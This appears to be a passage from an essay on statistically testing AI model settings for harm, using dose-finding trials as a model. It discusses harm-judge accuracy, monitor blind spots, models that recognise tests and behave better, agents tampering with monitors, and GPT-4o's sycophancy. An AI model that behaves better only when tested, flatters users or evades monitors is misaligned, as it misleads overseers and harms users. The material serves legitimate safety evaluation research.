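With 1,000 monitored replies and a human sample of 50 harmful and 150 harmless ones, the limit in the example falls from 6.8 to 4.4 per cent. Even unlimited monitored replies would raise it only to 4.7 per cent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human sample. Feng and colleagues designed this test for a single system. A GP design could instead treat sensitivity and specificity as unknowns with their own distributions and average over them when calculating the excess probability.

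### How well language models judge harm

People can't read every output of a busy AI system, so the harm monitor is often another language model. Some of these judges err mostly by raising false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with human reviewers on 500 replies from models that take audio input. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe replies and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found a similar pattern for agents with a memory of earlier tasks, where the judge missed 2 of 177 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. A search that relies on such a judge is slow and overcautious, but it rarely lets harm through.

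Other judges miss a great deal. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven of them on 35,508 replies to Chinese safety questions that the researchers had reworded in 21 ways. The best judge caught 63.5 per cent of the unsafe replies. When the rewording asked for an acrostic, the seven judges caught between 1 and 14 per cent. (A model helped to produce the reference labels, and experts audited samples of them.)

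Some types of harm are also easier to miss than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The hypothetical developer above wanted to limit reckless advice, which is probably one of the harder harms to monitor.

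Newer models still miss some of the difficult cases. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (November 2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of ten harmful replies that the paper calls "confident misses". These seem to be replies that another judge had confidently passed, so one in ten is not a general detection rate. On a set of less clear-cut replies, GPT-5.6-sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

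Automatic judges have particular trouble with replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers read 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, and considered 5,205 of them harmless. The researchers then gave other judges a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and many did little better than chance. Because one judge had already flagged every reply, the study can't be used to estimate how much harm judges miss in general. On some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, which is a reason not to rely on a panel of judges.

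A monitor can also fail after the judge has found the problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic safety gate reported none. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation. Its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

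The correction formula doesn't work for a monitor like this. If the gate never flags a conversation, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. Many of the defects also couldn't be seen in any single reply. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy late in the conversation and asked to confirm the order anyway, so a judge had to compare the new information with what was already in the cart. The developer therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole system, from the judge's reading of a full conversation to the count that enters the model.

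### When the errors change with the setting

The correction works only if the monitor is equally accurate at every setting. Suppose a higher steering strength raises the true harm rate from 10 to 20 per cent but also makes the harm subtler, so the monitor's sensitivity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The monitor then flags 6.8 per cent of replies at the lower strength and 6.6 per cent at the higher one. A developer who used the same correction for both would conclude that the higher strength was slightly safer.

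Changes in style alone can have this effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies in other styles. Human reviewers agreed that the rewriting almost never changed whether a reply was harmful, but some judges became much less accurate when the replies read like stories.

| Judge | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, as stories | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, as stories |
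|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Steering towards a warmer or more literary tone could plausibly change replies in a similar way. A developer who calibrated the HarmBench judge on the original replies would set a 10 per cent harm limit at 28.6 per cent of replies flagged. At a setting that turned replies into stories, the true harm rate could reach 29 per cent before the judge flagged 28.6 per cent of them. These rates are rough because they are based on only 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies.

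A judge can also become more likely to flag safe replies as harmful. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the judge wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of safe replies when the agent's memory was empty and 17 per cent when it was in use. A developer who measured the judge's accuracy only with the memory empty would overestimate how much harm the memory caused.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler (2026; not the Fiedler who tested SafeOpt) studied what happens when researchers compare two models using the same correction for both. The judges marked exam answers as right or wrong rather than harmful or harmless, but the mathematics is the same. On biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was between 0.09 and 0.18 for one model's answers and between 0.38 and 0.53 for the other's. The shared correction then produced a confident estimate that the wrong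 model was better. In his simulations, when the gap in judge quality between the two models was large enough, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

Two steering strengths of the same model may differ less than two models do, but it is safer to collect human labels at every setting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that the human-checked sample should come from the same sampling scheme as the outputs it is meant to correct. Otherwise the correction will be wrong if errors are more common in some kinds of content, such as risky or widely seen content.

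However, the developer most needs the safety test at untried settings, which have no outputs to label. One cautious option is to assume a low sensitivity until some outputs have been labelled. If sensitivity at the next strength might be as low as 0.25, the limit on flagged replies in the example falls from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent.

Searching over many settings makes the problem worse, because the search favours settings that look safe, including any that look safe only because the monitor misses their harm. Of the judges Eiras and colleagues tested, WildGuard had the lowest miss rate on the original replies, but it missed every harmful reply once they added harmless text before and after each one. An optimiser can end up at a setting that has the same effect without anyone intending it.

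### Models that recognise a test

Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do. Harm rates measured offline are then too low, even if every label is correct. Suppose a model does harm in 15 per cent of live conversations. In testing, it recognises 60 per cent of the tests and does no harm in those, but behaves as usual in the rest. Its measured harm rate would be about 6 per cent, which is below a limit of 10 per cent, and running more tests would not correct the error.

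The model behaves differently in the test than it does with users, so better labelling can't correct this bias. The bias may also vary between settings, since steering could change how often the model recognises a test. The developer therefore shouldn't give offline results the same weight as live ones, because thousands of tests could then outweigh the first few warnings from real use.

### Patients still under observation

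Researchers in dose-finding trials often have to choose the next dose before they know the effects of the last one. *Nonparametric overdose control with late-onset toxicity in phase I clinical trials* (Lin and Yin, 2017) cites a review of 36 trials in which 57 per cent of severe toxicities appeared late. Its main example is a trial of the oral cancer drug sonidegib, in which about three patients joined each month and doctors needed three months to find out whether a patient would have a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT).

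When the thirteenth patient arrived, six patients had taken dose 3. Two of them had experienced DLTs, and the other four were still under observation. The estimated DLT rate at that dose depended on how the team counted those four.

| How the team counts the four patients | DLT rate at dose 3 |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Treats them as having no DLT | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Gives each a fraction of a DLT | 2.65 of 6 (44%) |

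Leaving out patients who are still under observation exaggerates toxicity, because a dose-limiting toxicity enters the data as soon as it happens, while a patient without one enters only after three months. Counting these patients as safe understates toxicity and encourages the team to raise the dose too quickly.

The time-to-event CRM, which Cheung and Chappell introduced in 2000, weights each of these patients by how long doctors have watched them. In the simplest form, a patient who is a third of the way through the observation period has a weight w of one third. The patient contributes 1 − wπ(d) to the likelihood instead of 1 − π(d), and so counts roughly as a third of a patient who completed the period without a DLT. This weight assumes that DLTs are equally likely at any time. If most come late, a patient halfway through has faced less than half of the risk but still gets a weight of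 one half, which makes the dose look safer than it is.

Fractional designs learn the timing from the trial itself. If S(u) is the estimated share of patients who reach day u without a DLT, and the observation period ends on day τ, a patient who has reached day u without one counts as

(S(u) − S(τ)) / S(u)

of a DLT. This is the estimated chance that the patient will still have one before the period ends.

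In the sonidegib trial, one DLT occurred 29 days after treatment and the other 65 days after. Eleven patients had been followed for at least 29 days and seven for at least 65, so the estimated share without a DLT fell to 10/11 and then to 10/11 × 6/7, or 0.78. Patient 12 had been followed for only 12 days and counted as 1 − 0.78, or 0.22, of a DLT. Three others had been followed for between 29 and 65 days and counted as 1/7, or 0.14, each. Adding these to the two actual DLTs gives the 2.65 in the table.

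Lin and Yin's design uses an overdose rule like EWOC's, with a feasibility bound of 0.35, but assumes no fixed dose-toxicity curve. In their worked example, the rule moved down to dose 2 when it used the fractions, but stayed at dose 3 when it counted patients still under observation as safe. By the end of the example, four of the nine patients at dose 3 had had DLTs, or 44 per cent, well above the 33 per cent target. The trial in the example took about a year, compared with more than two and a half years if every decision had waited for complete results.

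Lin and Yin also simulated trials in which 70 per cent of DLTs occurred in the second half of the observation period. They measured how many more patients received an overdose than when results were available immediately.

| Design | Extra patients overdosed per trial |
|---|---|
| Lin and Yin's fractional overdose control | 1.0 |
| Time-to-event EWOC | 2.5 |
| Time-to-event CRM | 2.9 |
| Fractional BOIN | 7.0 |
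| Time-to-event cumulative cohort design | 7.1 |

Fractional BOIN fills in missing outcomes in the same way as Lin and Yin's design but did far worse, so the fractions alone can't explain the difference. BOIN and the cumulative cohort design use only the results at the current dose, so if a patient at a lower dose has a late DLT after the trial has moved up, that DLT doesn't affect the next decision. A GP links the doses, so it could use that result.

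Delay could be a bigger problem for AI systems because developers can move much faster. A company might run 10,000 conversations at a new setting in an hour, before following the advice has had time to harm any user. A fractional formula would not help at that point because, until someone has seen the first harm, S(u) is 1 throughout and every pending case counts as completely safe. Lin and Yin therefore follow every patient for the full period until the first DLT.

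Another protection is to limit the number of unresolved cases. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) describes a trial of a cancer drug, DZ-002, that can enrol a new patient only if no more than two others are still under observation. An AI developer could similarly cap the number of users exposed to a new setting until the outcomes for earlier users are known. This would give up much of the speed advantage, but without a cap the search may end before the first useful result arrives.

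### Milder and earlier signs

Milder side effects can provide a warning before the first DLT. The usual yes-or-no outcome treats a patient with no side effects and a patient with a troublesome grade 2 reaction as the same. The DZ-002 design separates them by using three outcomes: grade 0 or 1, grade 2, and a DLT. Its model is

Pr(grade 2 or worse) = F(η₁ + βx) and Pr(DLT) = F(η₂ + βx),

where x is the dose and F is the logistic curve. The slope β is the same in both, so evidence that moderate reactions rise quickly with dose is also evidence that DLTs will.

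The first patient gets 0.8 mg per kilogram of body weight. If that patient has no reaction of grade 2 or worse, the next gets 1.6 mg, the most the US Food and Drug Administration's doubling limit allows. After a grade 2 reaction, the next patient gets 1.2 mg, which is half the increase.

Tighiouart and Rogatko simulated 2,000 trials of 20 patients for each of several hypothetical drugs. When the true MTD was 12.4 mg and grade 2 or worse reactions affected 30 per cent of patients at the lowest dose, 23 per cent of patients got an overdose. When those reactions affected 80 per cent, only 17 per cent got an overdose, because the design raised doses more slowly. The simulations favour the design somewhat, since the simulated patients followed the model it assumes. Protection was weaker when the MTD was near the starting dose. With an MTD of 4.53 mg, about 23 per cent of trials had a DLT rate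 more than ten percentage points above the target.

A continuous measurement can give even more information. *A flexible dose-response modeling framework based on continuous toxicity outcomes* gives examples such as the concentration of a drug in the blood and the number of white blood cells. If a reading above 3 counts as a DLT, readings of 1.1 and 2.9 are both recorded as "no DLT", although 2.9 is a clear warning. When readings are normally distributed with a known spread, a rough calculation suggests that estimating a 10 per cent DLT rate with the same precision takes about three times as many yes-or-no outcomes as continuous readings. This reduction in the number of observations depends on the assumed distribution, because the team is using ordinary readings to predict extreme ones.

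AI systems also produce early signs of harm, such as an agent's attempt at a forbidden action that its permissions block, or a risk score that a judge gives instead of a verdict. A GP model could use either before serious harm occurs, if the sign rises and falls with the harm that matters. This needs to be checked in each case. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no consistent relationship between judges' scores and human ratings of harmfulness on a five-point scale, even after averaging several judges. An early sign that doesn't track harm is worse than none, because it can make an unsafe setting look well tested.

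### Harm compared with an alternative that nobody tried

Some harm can only be defined by comparison. A patient whose blood pressure falls by 12 points on a new drug may still have been harmed if the standard treatment would have lowered it by 20. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient at the same time, and statisticians call the unobserved one a counterfactual.

Avery and colleagues extend SafeOpt to this problem with a method called SafeOpt-CPC. A new treatment counts as safe if its outcome is no more than a tolerance ω worse than the outcome under the standard treatment. To estimate that missing outcome, the computer does the following:

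1. Take past results from the standard treatment and split them into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Use the training set to build a model that predicts a patient's outcome.
3. For each patient in the calibration set, subtract the prediction from the actual outcome.
4. Find a value that is at least as large as nearly all of these differences, leaving out a chosen share ε.
5. Add that value to the prediction for the new patient, which gives an upper bound on how well the standard treatment would have worked.

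Suppose there are 99 calibration patients and ε is 5 per cent. The computer sorts the 99 differences from smallest to largest and takes the 95th. If that difference is 6 points, and the model predicts that the standard treatment would lower the new patient's blood pressure by 10 points, the upper bound is 16. With a tolerance of 5, the new drug has to lower the patient's blood pressure by at least 11 points to count as safe.

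This bound, which comes from a technique called split conformal prediction, holds whatever the distribution of the errors. If the new patient resembles the calibration patients, the new difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration difference.

The results of these comparisons then go into the online conformal version of SafeOpt, which tightens or loosens its safety test as violations occur. Some violations will escape notice because the bound was too low, so the method has to aim for a lower rate of detected ones. If α is the share of violations that the user will accept, the new target is

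α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

For α at 5 per cent and ε at 1 per cent, α′ is about 4 per cent. In the proof, the two kinds of error add up to no more than α. This guarantee is best read as an average over a whole run. Avery and colleagues state their theorem as a probability of safety at each step, but the online method it relies on limits only the share of unsafe steps over the run.

SafeOpt-CPC was tested on a simulated chemical reaction, where the true counterfactual is known, and on film ratings. The aim in the film test was to recommend less popular films without lowering users' ratings much below those for the most popular ones. With α at 10 per cent and ten runs of each experiment, SafeOpt-CPC kept violations below the limit, while violations under ordinary Bayesian optimisation went far above it. SafeOpt-CPC was also more cautious than a version that knew the counterfactual outcomes, and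 many of the violations it detected were not real.

A poor prediction model makes the bound wider, so the search returns to the standard treatment more often but stays safe. A change in the population is more dangerous. If the past results came from younger patients than the current ones, the calibration differences need new weights, and in the experiments the guarantee failed when the weights were wrong. If the population drifts gradually, Avery and colleagues recommend giving the standard treatment at every other step to keep the calibration data current, which halves the speed of the search. Comparing with several standards also lowers the target. With four estimated outcomes at an ε of 1 per cent each, a limit of 5 per cent leaves only about 1 per cent.

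SafeOpt-CPC always counts the standard treatment as safe, so it can only show that a new setting is not much worse than the old one. That would be a poor safety criterion in a case like Anthropic's email test, where the unsteered model was already harmful.

AI developers have one advantage over doctors, which is that they can give the same prompt to the old version of a model and see what it would have said. They still can't see how the user would have reacted to that reply, or what the user would have done the following week. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions can show the average difference, but only for outcomes the developer measures.

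### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release.

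| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and debated whether the testers' doubts were enough to hold the update back. They released it because users in the trial had responded well, and OpenAI later called that decision wrong.

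An overdose rule would probably have allowed the update too, because no check counted sycophantic replies as harm. The monitor's sensitivity to such replies was therefore close to zero, and a larger trial would only have made the results look more reassuring. The trial compared the new version with the old one, as a test of relative harm should, but it measured how much people liked each version rather than how much harm each caused.

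User approval was also a misleading early sign. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and such ratings can favour agreeable replies. Adding them probably made the model more sycophantic, and users' preference for such replies could then have made the trial results look better. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

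The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A search that varied one setting at a time could miss such an interaction, just as two drugs that are tolerable separately can be too toxic together.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the trial results look good.

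## Checking whether the harm is too rare or the search too large

If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time of that update had one conversation a week, a harm that occurs in one in a million conversations would happen about 500 times a week. A developer who first tried a new setting on a few thousand people would probably not see it at all.

### How much testing a low limit takes

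With the flat prior used earlier for a single dose, the excess probability after n trials without harm is (1 − L)ⁿ⁺¹, where L is the limit on the harm rate. The table shows how many harmless trials a setting needs before it passes.

| Highest acceptable harm rate | Clean trials at a cutoff of 0.25 | Clean trials at a cutoff of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3 | 7 |
| 10% | 13 | 28 |
| 1% | 137 | 298 |
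| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,400 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 13,900 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1.4 million | about 3 million |

A trial with 40 participants and no harm would support a limit of about 3.3 per cent on the rate of harm at best. A single harmful result nearly doubles the number of observations needed, from 13,900 to about 26,900 for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Engineers who test self-driving cars face this problem too. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in avoiding deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives one example, in which cars must drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The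 formula above gives the same number of miles at a cutoff of 0.05.

According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. Waymo accumulated those miles by running a service in four metropolitan areas, so most of the evidence came after deployment.

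### Assumptions that shorten the test

The flat prior is a poor fit for a rare harm because it assigns a 50% probability that more than half of all trials are harmful. A more realistic prior can shorten the test, but when nobody has seen any harm, the result depends heavily on which prior the developer picks.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the developer replaces the flat prior, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1, with one whose parameters are 0.1 and 1. About 350 clean trials would then bring the chance that the harm rate is above the limit down to 25 per cent, compared with 13,900 under the flat prior. The new prior needs far fewer trials, even though it starts with a cautious-sounding 60 per cent chance that the rate is above the limit, because it gives only a 10 per cent chance to rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which are the hardest to tell from acceptable ones.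 The developer probably didn't intend to assume that those rates were so unlikely.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, try to remove such accidental claims. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the worst result. After n trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit L is at least

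θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ].

The developer's second prior implies a 32 per cent chance that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the developer keeps only that statement from the prior, the formula requires about 20,800 clean trials instead of 350.

Strong prior evidence reduces the testing required. If engineers were 90 per cent sure that a car was a hundred times safer than the limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the 275 million miles would fall to about 69 million. But someone has to justify the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. Engineers can't yet verify a large neural network this way.

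No single prior is cautious for every purpose. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the worst-case prior for a claim about the failure rate differs from the worst-case prior for a claim that the next 1,000 uses will go well.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. If harm depends mostly on the prompt, a thousand replies to the same ten prompts may be closer to ten trials than to a thousand. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they found cases where a run without failures gives less confidence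 than a run with some. This is probably because a long clean run could also mean that failures come in clusters and the test has not yet reached one, whereas isolated failures are evidence against clustering. They also found that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, because good results will eventually lower that confidence further.

A GP also saves trials by using clean results at one setting as evidence about neighbouring settings. Testing five steering strengths separately against a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 69,000 clean trials, but if all five had the same harm rate, 13,900 in total would be enough. Clean results can't show whether this sharing is justified, because five settings with no observed harm look the same whether or not their harm rates are related.

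Milder harms are more common and so give faster results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crashes involving automated and human drivers, cites a study by Kusano and colleagues of 7.1 million miles driven by Waymo cars. At the human death rate, one would expect less than a tenth of a death over that distance. But it was enough to find that the cars had 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers. To extend this to deaths, one has to assume that they fall about as much as milder crashes do. The two percentages differ, so using the fall in police-reported crashes to predict the fall in injury crashes would have erred on the cautious side, by predicting too small a fall.

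For an AI agent, blocked attempts at forbidden actions could serve the same purpose. If at most one attempt in 100 would have led to serious harm, then 137 tasks without an attempt support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of serious harm. If one attempt in five would lead to serious harm at a new setting, the same 137 tasks support a limit of only 1 in 500.

### Estimating rare failures offline

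When the harm is visible in a model's output, developers can estimate its probability offline. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by sending each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of them.

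To avoid sampling on that scale, Angell and colleagues steer the model towards harm, so that harmful replies become common, and then correct for the steering. For k replies from the steered model, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if a judge labels reply x harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of that reply from the original and the steered model. Suppose 50 of 500 steered replies are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it inherits the judge's mistakes.

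Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They start many replies, pause them at intervals and sort the unfinished replies into groups, first by the model's internal activations and later by a harm score. They generate about as many continuations from rare groups as from common ones, and weight each reply to keep the final estimate unbiased. For a toxic story ending with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best versions did as well as ordinary sampling with twice as many samples. A version that used only the harm score did worse than ordinary sampling. Estimates from single runs had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself.

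The two methods differ most when the definition of harm changes after the samples have been collected, for example because a developer realises that flattery can be harmful. Liu and colleagues widened their definition by lowering the score at which a reply counts as toxic, and reused the old samples. The true probability under the new definition was 2.9 in 10,000, and the best version of the new method also gave 2.9. Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.2, because it had concentrated on replies that were toxic under the old definition.

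Researchers have started to study what rare outputs look like as well as how often they occur. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, call the first kind of study "exploration". A developer could use it to decide which failures the harm monitor should count.

Estimates for single prompts don't show what will happen across all the prompts that users send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each test prompt's probability p of producing the harm, then fits a line through the ten most dangerous prompts to forecast p for even more dangerous ones. The line relates −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies log p by the same factor.

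In a hypothetical test, the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 probability of causing the harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 probability. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −4 and −3, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.75. If the same factor holds, the exponent is −2.25 for the worst prompt in 10,000, a probability of about 0.6 per cent, and about −1.7 for the worst in 100,000, or about 2 per cent.

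Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent of all forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is good for a forecast of this kind, but it could mean that a risk that appears to be 1 in 10,000 is really 1 in 1,000. All three methods are therefore better for ruling out bad settings before a live search than for approving a setting. They also measure only what the model writes, so they can't estimate harm that depends on what users do later.

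### Harm that can happen only once

A limit on a rate suits harms that people can count and recover from, but not an irreversible harm, such as an agent wiping the only copy of a hospital's records. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain the difference in terms of averages and totals. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100 per round over 10,000 rounds, and 1 in 1,000 per round over a million rounds. The average risk is ten times lower in the longer run, but catastrophe is practically certain in both. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each round, so the total risk over all rounds has to stay small.

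Live testing can't establish that an irreversible harm is rare enough. At a cutoff of 0.25, a setting whose risk is exactly at the limit has about a 75 per cent chance of causing the harm during the required number of trials. That chance is the same whether the limit is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and a stricter cutoff of 0.05 raises it to 95 per cent. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as offline tests, knowledge of how the system works or people who can recognise a dangerous action before it happens.

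### A guardrail based on the worst plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. Like a dose-finding design, the guardrail starts with a set of theories about the world and updates their probabilities with Bayes' theorem. EWOC adds up the probabilities of all the theories under which a dose is too toxic, whereas the guardrail finds the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. It rejects the action if the probability of harm under that theory is above a threshold.

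To decide which theories are plausible, the computer ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to EWOC's.) The main proposition is that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every step is no higher than the highest risk under any theory kept. The proof doesn't need independent data, which is important because a search chooses its own tests. Another proposition uses a single cautious theory, but it needs independent data and holds only after an unknown number of observations.

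The guardrail can be applied to the invented steering run, where the limit was 10 per cent. After the first clean batch at strength 1, the six harm curves had probabilities of 1, 10, 19, 23, 23 and 23 per cent.

| α | Curves kept | Highest harm at strength 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 2% | Allow |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5% | Allow |
| 0.1 | 5 | 15% | Reject |
| 0.01 | 6 | 30% | Reject |

EWOC allowed strength 2 at this point, with an excess probability of 0.11. The guardrail's guarantee would hold with 95 per cent probability only if α were below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. With α that low, the developer would need five clean batches at strength 1, instead of one, before trying strength 2. The guarantee also requires the true curve to be among the six.

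Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game where an agent chooses among ten levers on a machine. Each lever has or lacks each of ten features, and its average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. The agent learns about the list from the rewards and tends to choose levers that it expects to pay well. But if a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 rounds, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

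The guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, so explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, which meant few explosions but little reward. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the risk over all theories, and was sometimes worse on both safety and reward. Because there are 1,024 possible hidden lists, a 95 per cent guarantee would need α below about 1 in 20,000, which is so low that the agent could hardly act.

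The estimates were also least reliable for dangerous actions. Averaged over all actions, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the proposition requires, but the overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Testing a safety rule only by its average accuracy could therefore hide underestimates for dangerous actions.

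One guardrail in the experiment used the true probabilities, but the machine still exploded often because the threshold of 10 per cent per action was too loose. As with SafeOpt, the risk builds up over a whole run, and a 10 per cent risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

The guardrail might help when an agent interferes with the harm monitor, a problem that overdose control doesn't address. Two theories, "harm has occurred" and "the monitor has recorded harm", fit the data equally well until the monitor first fails. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories, so it could block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful. Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before anyone can use the guardrail in practice, including how to calculate the probabilities for realistic sets of theories and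 how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimates.

### Asking for help instead of trying

Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the learner a mentor so that it never has to learn from harm. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks what the mentor would do and does the same. The learner never finds out how close it came to a catastrophe.

In general, this isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the learner asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into more regions than the learner has questions, and the right action in one region gives no information about the others. The learner has to guess in most regions, and the small risks of wrong guesses add up.

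The result is better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that usually follows what it has learned, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and always asks when the situation is too different from any in which the mentor took the planned action. As the number of rounds T grows, the learner's total extra risk over the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks both go to zero.

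Both bounds shrink slowly when situations have many dimensions. With n dimensions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the extra risk after T rounds shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the share of questions as T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million rounds, these are 0.01 and 0.1 in one dimension, but 0.52 and 0.72 in ten dimensions, which guarantee very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody can reset the system.

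When tuning a language model, a developer could use the same idea by having the model draft replies under a new setting and having a person check them before any user sees them. Harmful drafts would then count as evidence without hurting anyone, as long as the reviewer recognised them. But for a limit of 1 in 10,000, the reviewer would still have to read about 13,900 clean drafts.

### Many settings at once

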